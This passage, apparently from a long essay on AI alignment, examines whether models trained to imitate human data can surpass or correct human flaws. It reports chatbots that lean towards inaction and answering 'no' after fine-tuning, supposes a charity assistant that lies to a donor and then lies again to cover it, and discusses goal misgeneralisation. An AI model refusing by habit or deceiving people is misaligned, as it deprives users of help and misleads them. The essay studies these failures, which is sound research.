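Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when a model can outperform everyone who produced its training data. They first proved that plain imitation can't achieve this in a simple setting where each demonstrator is equally likely to have answered any given question. A perfect imitator's answers are then a mixture of the demonstrators' answers, so its average score is the average of their scores. If three demonstrators score 30, 40 and 50, the imitator averages 40. They note that the result might change if some demonstrators were more likely to answer certain questions, for example if better demonstrators answered more of the hard ones.

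They also proved that a low enough temperature lets the imitator beat the best demonstrator whenever always choosing the demonstrators' most common answer would. This condition holds for a single expert who usually plays correctly but sometimes moves at random, and for several experts who are each strong on different questions and guess on the rest.

To test this, they trained small language models, with 50 million parameters, on games drawn from a collection of about a billion human games on the website Lichess. One model saw only games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without being shown the board or told the rules. Each then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move five times in a row.

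At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform the players it was trained on.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% to 39.95%. The gain came from a small number of positions where the chance rose by more than five percentage points, while for most moves the temperature made little difference. At the lower temperature the model also chose Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This is what one would expect if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and blunder at different moments.

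Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They found that, in positions that occurred often enough to compare, players' choices varied less as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. A 1500-rated player's remaining mistakes may come from ideas that other players at that level share. This explanation fits the results, but the results cover only three rating limits.

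The same group found that lower temperatures also helped language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They caution that removing errors this way isn't evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert couldn't. In the case of the two sisters' house, a low temperature could produce the settlement that most mediators would propose on a good day, but it couldn't produce one that no mediator would propose.

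### Choosing whom to copy

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), by Natalie Abreu and three members of the chess team, calls the effect seen in chess "skill denoising" and distinguishes it from two others. In skill selection, a model answers each question like the demonstrator who knows most about it. In skill generalisation, it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.

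Selecting the best writer to copy on each subject explains much of what makes language models useful. A model can answer a question about kidneys as a nephrologist would and one about leases as a property lawyer would, although no single author knew both subjects. Selection could also help with values, since someone who has nursed the dying knows things about dignity that most writers don't. But on a disputed moral question, choosing the best writer requires a view about which side is right.

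A model may also outperform its demonstrators because of abilities it had before training on their examples. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training GPT-4 on the answers, mistakes included, of a model with about GPT-2's ability. This stood in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They measured how far the training raised GPT-4's score from the weak model's score toward the score GPT-4 would reach if trained on correct answers. If those two scores were 60% and 90%, a score of 75% would recover half the gap.

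OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2, to test whether a student could outperform its teacher, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between its teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. When the researchers changed the training so that GPT-4 could keep confident answers that disagreed with its teacher, it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. The effect was much weaker in predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is the task closest to values.

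The experiment shows that a capable student need not copy its teacher's scattered mistakes. The student can still learn mistakes that follow a pattern. Burns and colleagues also pointed out that GPT-4's training data already included many examples of people doing these tasks well. A future system trained by people won't have examples written by anyone wiser than people. The experiment's tests depend on questions with known answers, so they can't show whether a student has improved on its teacher's moral judgement.

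### What plays the part of checkmate

The chess experiment has a clear result because chess has a standard of success, checkmate, that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the moves. If players at every level believed in a bad opening, their results against Stockfish would still show that it was bad. The researchers could therefore see that a low temperature improved two models but not the third.

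Moral advice has no agreed answer key, so the same researchers couldn't have told whether a low temperature improved it. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that removing human biases from a language model involves an ethical choice. Mental shortcuts serve people well in many situations, so somebody has to decide which ones the model should keep. One criterion could be how well a bias works in practice, but for a moral bias, people would first have to agree on what counts as working well.

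*When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) considers people who control a robot arm with a joystick. The joystick moves the arm in only a few directions at a time, and the person has to switch modes to use the others. The arm could move in all directions at once, but a robot that imitates the demonstrations copies their slow, separate movements.

Li and colleagues use demonstrations to teach a robot arm the goal rather than the movements. Their program learns to give each position a value, which estimates how close the arm is to finishing, based on how many steps the demonstrator still needed from there. If the value falls by a tenth with each step away from the goal, the finished position has a value of 1, a position five steps earlier 0.59 and one ten steps earlier 0.35. The robot then practises, and each movement earns a reward equal to the rise in value.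 Because the reward doesn't depend on which movements the person made, a shortcut earns the same total reward in less time.

During practice, the robot reaches positions that no demonstrator visited, where the estimates may be unreliable. The program therefore checks how much its estimate varies when it randomly switches off parts of the network. When the robot passes from one trusted position to another, the program fills in the values between them. On a real arm, this reduced the time to pick up and place an object from 100 seconds to 12.

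The extra information comes from the robot's own attempts and from knowing that every demonstration ends with the task done. The method assumes that the demonstrators pursue the right goal and are limited only by their controls. Records of family quarrels don't meet that condition. Some quarrels end in estrangement, and others may end in a settlement only because one side was too tired to go on.

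People can also help with tasks they cannot demonstrate. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, Song, Mittal and Jain (2026) gave operators tasks such as using a robot to carry a plate of eight small tomatoes. Without assistance, the operators succeeded in at most one attempt out of ten, but they could easily say what went wrong, for example that the plate had tilted too far.

Song and colleagues built a system in which an AI coding agent writes rules that limit dangerous commands, then revises them after studying recordings of successes and failures. One job was to pass a marker pen from one hand to the other and stand it on a table. In nine of the ten attempts after the first revision, the robot stood the marker upright and then knocked it over while letting go. The agent then added a rule that held the hand still while the fingers opened. With refined rules, the operators succeeded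 in 70–90% of attempts across three jobs, and robots trained on the recordings succeeded in 60–70%.

A developer could use people's moral judgements in the same way, to steer a system away from failures common in its training text. But this would work well only where people agree on what counts as a failure, as they do about spilled tomatoes.

### Common misconceptions and old books

TruthfulQA (Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, 2021) provided early evidence that imitation copies shared errors. It tested language models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question, for example, is what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles a lot. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful. As a model gets better at predicting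 human text, it also gets better at predicting what people who believe a myth would write.

That trend didn't continue in assistants. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at this test before post-training, but improved greatly after it. Text prediction had evidently taught the model both the myth and the correction, and post-training made it more likely to give the correction. The trainers could do this because they could find out which was true.

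TruthfulQA is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of leading models. Its questions and answers have been on the internet for years, so later models' training data may include them. In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could correctly answer about four in five of its multiple-choice items without using the question. The test's creators then published a revised version with two answer options per question.

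No equivalent, universally accepted list of moral misconceptions exists, but old books come close, because most people now reject some of the moral views in them. Some researchers have trained language models, such as Talkie, only on text from before a cut-off year. These models provide a cleaner test than ProgressGym's historical stand-ins, which had already been trained on modern text.

If imitation copies shared errors, a model of this kind should express the moral views of its period in roughly the proportions in which people wrote them down. Sampling at a low temperature should make it more conventional than its sources. Suppose that 10% of the writers on a subject favoured votes for women and 90% opposed them. At a temperature of 1, one answer in ten would support the reform. At 0.25, the ratio of support to opposition would be 0.1⁴ to 0.9⁴, so about one answer in 6,600 would support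 it. A low temperature suppresses the reformers' view in the same way that it suppresses a chess player's blunder, because both depart from what most people did.

A user could get reformers' arguments from such a model just by asking it to write as a reformer. If the model was asked to examine its own opinions and moved towards a view that hardly anyone in its training text held but later generations adopted, that would support the hope that human writing teaches a method for extending values. For a fair test, researchers would have to keep later material, including modern introductions to old books, out of the training text. They would also have to check the post-training data, since dialogues written by a modern person or AI could introduce modern opinions.

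### Moral decisions in present assistants

The effects of majority voting and temperature are both reasons to expect an imitator to have human flaws, perhaps stronger ones. The best-known comparison of moral decisions finds stronger flaws but traces them to a different source.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same dilemmas to people and to four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. Others set the best overall result against a moral rule, as in assisted suicide.

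Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than harm allowed by doing nothing. The models had a stronger omission bias than people did. They were also more altruistic than people in the first kind of dilemma, but mostly when altruism meant leaving things as they were. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time in those cases, and about half the time when it meant acting. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

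A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no" whatever the question was, a bias that people hardly have. A model might answer "no" when asked whether a woman should leave a meeting to help her roommate, and "no" again when asked whether she should stay. Both biases reappeared in a third study, based on everyday problems from the online forum Reddit. 404 Media reports that rewording the question in that study shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

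Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases in a final study, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. They compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chatbot, and Centaur, which was further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases, so they concluded that the biases probably arise when developers fine-tune a model as a chatbot.

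Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour in a chatbot. The imitation stage was not the main problem in this case, and more imitation of human choices didn't create the biases. A plausible explanation is that raters mark an assistant down more for recommending a drastic step than for advising someone to wait. Each rater might have only a mild preference for caution, but training that rewards the higher-rated answer every time could turn it into a strong one. The comparison covers only one family of models, so other chatbots may have acquired their biases differently.

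Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They studied 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect, in which people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example instructions and answers. The trained models' biases were more alike when they shared a base model than when they shared a set of examples, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than from the examples. On a measure of how distinct the groups were, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by examples scored 0.028. The same pattern appeared in models based on Llama 2 and Mistral.

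The two results are compatible. The base models that Itzhak and colleagues used showed little bias before fine-tuning. On a scale from −1 to 1, OLMo's score for one bias in logical reasoning rose from 0.00 to 0.53 after its original fine-tuning, and T5's rose from 0.03 to 0.39. Fine-tuning therefore made the biases visible, while the base model largely determined which ones appeared. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that text prediction leaves latent tendencies that affect behaviour only later. Their models are small and old, and their tests don't include moral dilemmas, so their account is only a possible explanation of the omission bias in chatbots.

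### Biases in the answer and biases in the form

Some of the inconsistency may have little to do with values. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral verdict. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models leaned towards answering "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing with the statement.

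Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates three biases that a yes-or-no question mixes together. A model may favour the word "no", the last option, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang varied the wording, order and labels independently across 20 dilemmas, running about 1.35 million trials on ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent bias when its step-by-step reasoning was switched off. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, its answers leaned towards "no" by 0.91, of which 0.70 came from the word itself and 0.21 from its position on the page. The model had no clear tendency to reject proposals. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased in the ordinary test, at 0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it leaned by 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question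 proposed. With more reasoning, this fell to 0.22. Every model had at least one measurable bias of form, and newer models weren't consistently better.

Huang also let the models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of them, and the decisions correlated with the models' separate ratings of how acceptable each action was, typically at 0.87. Much of the yes–no bias therefore seems to arise when a model turns a fairly stable judgement into a "yes" or "no". The bias still matters when software acts on that word, such as a filter that asks a model whether a request is acceptable. Huang's test doesn't bear on omission bias, which concerns what the model decides.

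Not all models lean towards inaction, either. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested two OpenAI models a thousand times each on a dilemma about a runaway trolley. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2% of the time. Since both models come from the same company, a difference this large probably reflects how OpenAI trained them more than any difference in the human writing in their training data.

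Broader comparisons with people are mixed. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) finds that the moral preferences of 15 models differ consistently from those of the general public and moral philosophers. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tests 52 models on dilemmas about self-driving cars and finds the larger ones fairly close to human judgements, though new versions don't reliably move closer. Outside ethics, *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) finds human-like cognitive biases in 17.8–57.3% of instances. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) finds that larger and more advanced models answer more like people when an economic question depends on preferences. Present assistants clearly retain a good deal of human judgement, but post-training has changed them too much for us to infer directly from their moral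 answers what imitation produces.

### Which flaws go and which remain

Whether imitation copies, averages out or amplifies a human flaw depends on how many people share the flaw and on what developers do with the model after it has learned to imitate. The table applies to a base model that has learned human text accurately.

| Kind of flaw | Sampling at temperature 1 | Sampling at a low temperature | Training on human ratings | Training on a checked result |
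|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional slips that differ between people | Keeps them at the human rate | Removes most | Removes those that raters notice | Removes those that affect the result |
| A prejudice most writers reject | Keeps it in proportion | Nearly removes it | Removes it if raters reject it too | Removes it if it affects the result |
| A prejudice most writers hold | Keeps it in proportion | Strengthens it | Keeps or strengthens it if raters hold it | Removes it if it affects the result |
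| A blind spot everyone shares | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Removes it only if the result exposes it |
| A mild preference among raters, such as for caution | Keeps it at the level in the text | Depends on how common it is in the text | Can strengthen it a great deal | Has no direct effect |

The last column is the strongest, but it requires a check that nobody can supply for most moral questions. A developer who relies on the other columns has to know which row a habit belongs to before deciding what to do about it. Lowering the temperature makes both the nurse's patience and the common prejudice appear more consistently, and their frequencies in the text don't show which one is the flaw. Identifying the flaw requires the kind of model of human mistakes that Christiano considers very hard to write.

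## What an imitator does where no demonstration applies

Voting and temperature work on choices that people have already recorded, so they don't help in situations missing from the training data. An imitator can easily reach such a situation through its own small mistakes. Engineers studied this problem in robots and video games years before chatbots became common.

### How small mistakes add up

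Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings hardly ever show a car with two wheels on the verge. If the program drifts there, it has few examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything it has seen. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the total error from such mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task.

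Let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the share of steps on which the program departs from the expert, measured in the situations that the expert meets. If each step can cost at most 1, then

Extra cost ≤ T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the extra loss is at most 10. If a mistake never affected later steps, it would be only 0.1.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some tasks reach this limit. Because ε is an average over the whole task, all the mistakes may fall on the first step. A program that takes a wrong turning at the start 10% of the time, and otherwise drives perfectly on the expert's route, has an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps. If the wrong turning spoils all 100 steps, the program spoils 0.1 × 100, or 10, steps on average. If the risk is instead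 0.001 at every step, and a mistake spoils that step and every later one, the average is about 4.9.

An assistant that writes letters for a charity could go wrong in the same way. It might tell a donor that a village well is finished when the builders have barely started. The honest letter-writers in its training data rarely had to write the next letter after a claim like that, but dishonest ones did, and many of them told another lie to protect the first.

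Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a related effect in language models. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history was flawless, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models were no less prone to this further drop.

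A faithful imitator should make more mistakes when its earlier work contains mistakes. If a page of sums already has several errors, a careless person probably wrote it, and the next sum is likely to be wrong too. By the same reasoning, a lie in a model's earlier letters is some evidence that the writer is a liar, although Sinha and colleagues tested only arithmetic. Models that reason step by step before they answer did not show the effect.

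Because errors compound, a small gain in accuracy per step can also greatly increase the number of steps a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, it has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is about 69 steps when p is 99% and 693 when p is 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5, which reasons before answering, could carry out more than 2,100 steps of their task in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

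Real tasks don't follow the formula closely. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems that work on long tasks, describes a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model broke down in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to how much text the model had to keep track of. *LEAD* (2026) argues that larger models make fewer mistakes per step, but that this alone does not stop errors from compounding. It argues that a system has to break a long task into parts to stay reliable.

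### Asking the expert again

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The program first learns from the expert's recordings. Then it acts, and the researchers note every situation it reaches, including the car on the verge. The expert says what they would have done in each one. The researchers add these answers to the data, retrain the program on everything collected so far, and repeat. They tested the method on a racing game, where the expert was a person, and on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that played almost perfectly.

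Because the program now learns from the situations it actually gets into, the limit on its extra cost falls from T²ε to roughly

uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the program itself reaches, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert needs three steps to get the car off the verge, u is about 3, and with the earlier numbers the limit falls from 10 to 0.3. But if nobody can repair the damage, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. A doctor who reveals a patient's secret makes this kind of mistake, because no later action can make it secret again.

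Post-training resembles DAgger in that people judge replies the model itself has written. This should help with familiar mistakes. Most people know that after misleading the donor, the charity's assistant should write again and correct the statement, and a developer could collect thousands of such corrections.

However, DAgger requires the expert's answer in every situation the program visits. Any competent driver can say how to steer from the verge back onto the road, but nobody has that kind of competence in a moral situation that no person has faced. People would still answer if a developer asked them, and the developer might hope their mistakes would cancel out.

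Networks can learn from surprisingly poor answers. Simplicia, the optimist in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, mentions an experiment in which a network learned to recognise handwritten digits from training data with twenty unreliable labels for every correct one. It succeeded as long as the right label was slightly more common than any wrong one. If the twenty labels were chosen at random from the ten digits, each digit would receive about two of them, and the correct label would bring the right digit's total to about three. The network needs that small lead, but people who answer a question far outside their experience may not favour the right answer at all, and if they share a prejudice, they will favour a wrong one.

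### When length does not matter

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that the penalty for length can disappear even without an expert to consult, when the imitator is trained with the logarithmic loss that language models use. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) summarises and builds on this result.

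Suppose the training process picks the best of M candidate models after seeing n complete demonstrations. Let D be the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much the chosen model's whole sequences of actions differ in probability from the expert's. With probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ) / n

The formula doesn't depend on the number of steps in the task. With a million candidates, 100,000 demonstrations and δ set at 1%, D is at most about 0.019, so on any measure of quality from 0 to 1, the model's average score is at most that far below the expert's.

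This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. A longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer. The logarithmic penalty is also large when a model gives a low probability to something the expert did. In the example of the wrong turning, 100,000 recordings would include 100,000 correct first steps, and a model that still got that step wrong 10% of the time would score worse than one that didn't.

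The guarantee holds only if one of the candidates behaves exactly like the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues study the case where none does, which they call misspecification. If the closest candidate has a squared distance of 0.0001 from the expert, next-token training can produce a model whose squared distance is on the order of 0.0001 times the number of steps, or about 0.1 after a thousand steps. They prove that no training objective that adds up a separate penalty for each token can avoid this growth in general. Another method can avoid it in principle, but it requires too much computation to be practical.

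Misspecification is likely when a model learns values, because people often act on things they don't write down. A nurse may call a doctor because she dislikes the colour of a patient's face, but record only the call in her notes. A model that learns from the notes can't copy her decision exactly, however large it is, because the notes leave out what she saw.

Foster, Block and Misra's result assumes demonstrations of the task, drawn from the same range of starting situations in which the model will later act. If the model starts outside that range, their formula gives no guarantee, even when the candidates include a perfect copy.

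Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that a learner can often handle cases its expert never covered, as long as those cases share structure with ones the expert did cover. For example, a network can learn from a slow program that solves small planning problems, then solve problems too big for that program. But a new moral situation usually resembles familiar ones in several ways, and the data may not show which resemblance matters.

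### Rules that agree on familiar cases

Two rules can give almost the same answers on every case in the data and opposite answers elsewhere. Suppose an assistant makes x decisions a year for its user, and people rate how much this improves the user's life. Under rule A, the benefit is x, so more help is always better. Under rule B, the benefit is x − 0.001x², because too much help crowds out the user's own judgement.

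| Decisions per year (x) | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 500 | 500 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | −2,000 |

At ten decisions a year, the rules differ by 1%. At 1,000, the arrangement rule A recommends is no better under rule B than having no assistant, and at 2,000 it is a disaster under rule B. A system that followed rule A would take over as many decisions as it could, while one that followed rule B would stop at 500, where the benefit is greatest.

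A developer who knew that one of these two rules was right could tell which with fairly little data. If individual ratings at x = 10 typically miss the true value by 0.5, the average of 100 ratings will typically miss it by 0.05, which is enough to detect a difference of 0.1. But the developer would also have to consider other rules, such as a rule C that matches rule A up to 100 decisions a year and then falls by one point for each further decision, so that 1,000 decisions would get a rating of −800. Ratings of cases with up to 100 decisions a year could not distinguish rule C from rule A, however many the developer collected. Training might favour rule A because it is the simplest, but rule A could still be wrong.

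Alexander (2018) discusses a milder version of this problem in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm in a group rarely has the strongest grip. His essay develops an earlier post, *Why the tails come apart*, which gives other examples of good but imperfect predictors, such as height in basketball and serve speed in tennis.

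Suppose arm and grip strength follow bell curves with a very high correlation of 0.9. Among a million people, the strongest arm will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average. That person's expected grip strength is 0.9 times as far above average, or about 4.4 standard deviations, and around half a dozen people will have a stronger grip. Choosing the person with the strongest arm would therefore probably miss the strongest grip, but it would still find an exceptional one. Rules A and B are more dangerous because their relationship reverses, so the best choice under one can be among the worst under the other.

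Alexander applies the idea to morality. People who disagree about what makes an action right mostly agree that they should feed their children and not steal, so a record of everyday conduct hardly distinguishes their theories. The theories give different answers in extreme cases. If pleasure is all that matters, the best use of the universe might be to turn all its matter into nervous tissue in a state of bliss, which most people who value pleasure would consider a horrible waste.

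### How many people there should be

Ordinary moral experience does not settle how to compare populations of different sizes. Suppose each person's life has a welfare score, where zero means the life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. One rule ranks outcomes by total welfare, and another by average welfare.

When a choice doesn't change how many people exist, the two rules always agree, because the total is the average multiplied by a fixed number of people. A clinic with 1,000 patients might choose between a treatment that leaves them with an average score of 62 and one that leaves them with an average of 60. The totals are 62,000 and 60,000, so both rules favour the first treatment. Nearly all the moral decisions people write about are like this. A model could learn from millions of them without getting any evidence about which rule people were following, or whether they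 were following either.

The rules disagree when the number of people changes a great deal.

| Outcome | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperous world | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
| Crowded world | 10 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion | 1 |

The crowded world is more than twelve times as good by the total, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion. The average gives the answer most people prefer here, but it fails in other cases. Suppose a million people live in torment, each with a score of −50, and someone could create another million with scores of −40. The average would rise from −50 to −45, so the average rule would favour creating them.

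A third rule subtracts a threshold from each person's welfare before adding up the total. With a threshold of 10, the prosperous world scores 700 billion and the crowded one −90 trillion. But this rule implies that creating someone whose welfare is 5 makes the world worse, even if their life is good for them and harms nobody.

People do make decisions about population when they have children. Adding a child with a welfare of 40 to a world of eight billion people who average 60 raises the total by 40 and lowers the average by about 0.0000000025. The two rules give different answers, but parents don't use either one, and they decide mostly for reasons to do with their own families. Records of their choices are therefore evidence of how people feel about having one more child, but very little evidence about adding trillions of people.

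Philosophers have written about the subject for decades, but they disagree, and a perfect imitator would reproduce their disagreement. Its answer would depend on whose style the prompt suggested. A system might reach a new verdict by reflecting on the philosophers' arguments, but that would take more than imitation. A system that had learned only from ordinary decisions could have adopted any of the three rules, and its developers might not find out which until it advised a government or a company on a choice on which the rules differed.

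### The coin and the right-hand edge

The same ambiguity can affect what a system pursues. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a goal its developers did not intend. Such a system may look competent, whereas anyone watching the steering program on the verge can see that its skill has failed.

The standard example is the game that Simplicia mentions, in which the coin always lay at the right-hand edge during training. A program that seeks the coin and a program that runs to the right would earn the same score in training, and could make exactly the same moves. Which one training produced would therefore depend on which habit was easier for the network to learn. The experiment used reinforcement learning, but an imitator would face the same problem if it were trained on an expert player running to the right and picking up the coin.

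The remedy Simplicia describes, moving the coin in a couple of percent of levels, works because it only has to break a tie between the program that runs right and the one that seeks the coin. If the coin lies elsewhere in 200 of the 10,000 levels and the program that runs right misses it each time, that program scores 9,800, so training can favor the one that seeks the coin.

Doomimir, the pessimist in the dialogue, dislikes the word "misgeneralisation" because it suggests that the network drew the wrong lesson. Running right was a correct lesson from those levels. The developers wanted something else, but as Doomimir says, "The goals you wanted aren't a property of the training data itself." He expects that anyone who really understood language models would find thousands of similar cases inside them.

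They also disagree about adversarial examples, which are inputs that look ordinary to people but that a network gets badly wrong. Doomimir regards them as a sign that a learned function has strange errors in places nobody has checked, and he expects a powerful system to find and exploit those errors. Simplicia replies that such inputs often work through features that people don't notice but that do help the network predict. If so, the errors have a cause people can understand, and training on more varied examples could remove them. But her reply also implies that the network relies on something other than what people had in mind, as the coin program did.

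For moral concepts, finding the hidden assumption may be easier than supplying the missing answer. Suppose a man borrows £1,000 from his sister, and a new technology then makes an exact copy of him. Both men remember promising to repay her. In every recorded loan, the borrower's body and memories stayed together, just as the coin and the right-hand edge did. A model could have learned that a debt belongs to whoever has the original body, or to whoever remembers making the promise, and either rule would fit all the records equally well.

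A developer who thought of this in advance could add thousands of stories about copied borrowers to the training data. But each story would need an ending in which somebody pays, so the developer would have to decide whether the copy owes the money, the original owes it, or each owes half. The model would learn the developer's opinion. The designers of the coin game didn't have this problem, because they knew that they wanted the coin and could give the right score wherever they put it.

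### Testing a model on an unfamiliar case

Modern assistants can discuss the copied borrower fluently, and some researchers take such answers as evidence that models already extend human moral judgement well to new situations. Others reply that the situation isn't new to the model. Novelists have written about duplicates for generations, philosophers have argued about them, and readers have posted their reactions online. A good answer may therefore come from the training text, like an answer about any other much-discussed subject.

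This makes a fair test hard to design. Researchers could ask a model trained on no text from after 1930 about the patient on a ventilator whose brain has stopped functioning, describing him in some versions as "a warm, breathing man" and in others as "a body whose brain has died". If the verdict changed with the description, the model would have no settled way of extending its idea of death. The researchers would also need to vary the order and labels of the possible answers, since Huang found that these alone can shift a model's moral verdicts.

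If the model consistently judged the patient to be dead, as most doctors now do, that would be evidence that it extends the concept as doctors did, but not that the doctors were right. A bad result would also be hard to interpret, because a model trained only on old books has seen far less text than a leading assistant and might fail simply because it is less capable.

Another drawback of using later human opinion as the standard is that people may not be good at extending their own values either. An ancient Egyptian would probably be shocked that hardly anyone today worships Ra. We might say that he would agree with us if he thought about it long enough, but he could say the same about us.

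People may still have an advantage over a system that learned its concepts from text. Some alignment researchers point out that words such as "flourishing" and "helpful" are nearly synonyms for "good". When someone considers whether a strange future counts as human flourishing, she imagines it from several angles and notices whether it appeals to her. The concept seems to cover new cases easily because she is consulting her own sense of what is good. A system without that sense might only compare the new case with the examples it associates with the word, and its answer could be badly wrong if those associations conflict. Critics of this argument reply that current models also reason in detail about odd cases, using moral intuitions picked up in training, and that it is unclear whether these intuitions are worse than people's.

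Researchers can test whether the training text determines a model's answer to a question, even when nobody knows the right answer. They could train ten models on the same text, each from a different random starting point, and ask each one about the copied borrower. If the models agreed about ordinary loans but disagreed about the copied borrower, the text would not have determined the answer, and any one model's answer would depend partly on its starting point. If all ten agreed about the copied borrower, the text might have determined the answer, or the models' common design might have led them to it.

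## Whether values learned from human data survive training past human level

Ten models that agree about the copied borrower might stop agreeing after more training. Developers train their systems further with reinforcement learning, largely on mathematics and programming problems whose answers can be checked. They hope to make the systems more capable than the people whose writing the systems learned from. Any values a system learned from that writing would have to survive the extra training and then guide choices that none of the writers understood.

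### No superintelligence to copy

In *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, J Bostock doubts that values learned from human data would survive training past human level. Bostock accepts, for the sake of argument, the persona selection model, in which post-training picks out one of the many characters a base model can simulate. Bostock thinks this works for now because helpful and harmless people appear throughout the training text. But superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, appears in that text only in fiction, where it is limited to its author's ideas. As reinforcement learning takes the Assistant past human level, the model has to extrapolate.

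Bostock imagines a Claude-run robot making coffee when a baby gets in its way. A friendly character wouldn't suggest kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it came up. People have written a great deal about how to treat babies. Bostock then asks what the same character would think about "plorking humanity's greenge", a made-up phrase for choices that only a superintelligence could understand.

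People would face such choices too if they became far more intelligent. Bostock describes a way of becoming so that many might accept. They take a drug that raises intelligence, compare their new thoughts with their old diaries, and find after stopping the drug that they still agree with their smarter selves. Their friends see no change in their values, and they have thousands of years to think. Bostock says a person has a picture of how the world is and another of how she would like it to be, and adjusts both as she learns. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for correct programs and proofs, and strengthens whatever calculations produced them.

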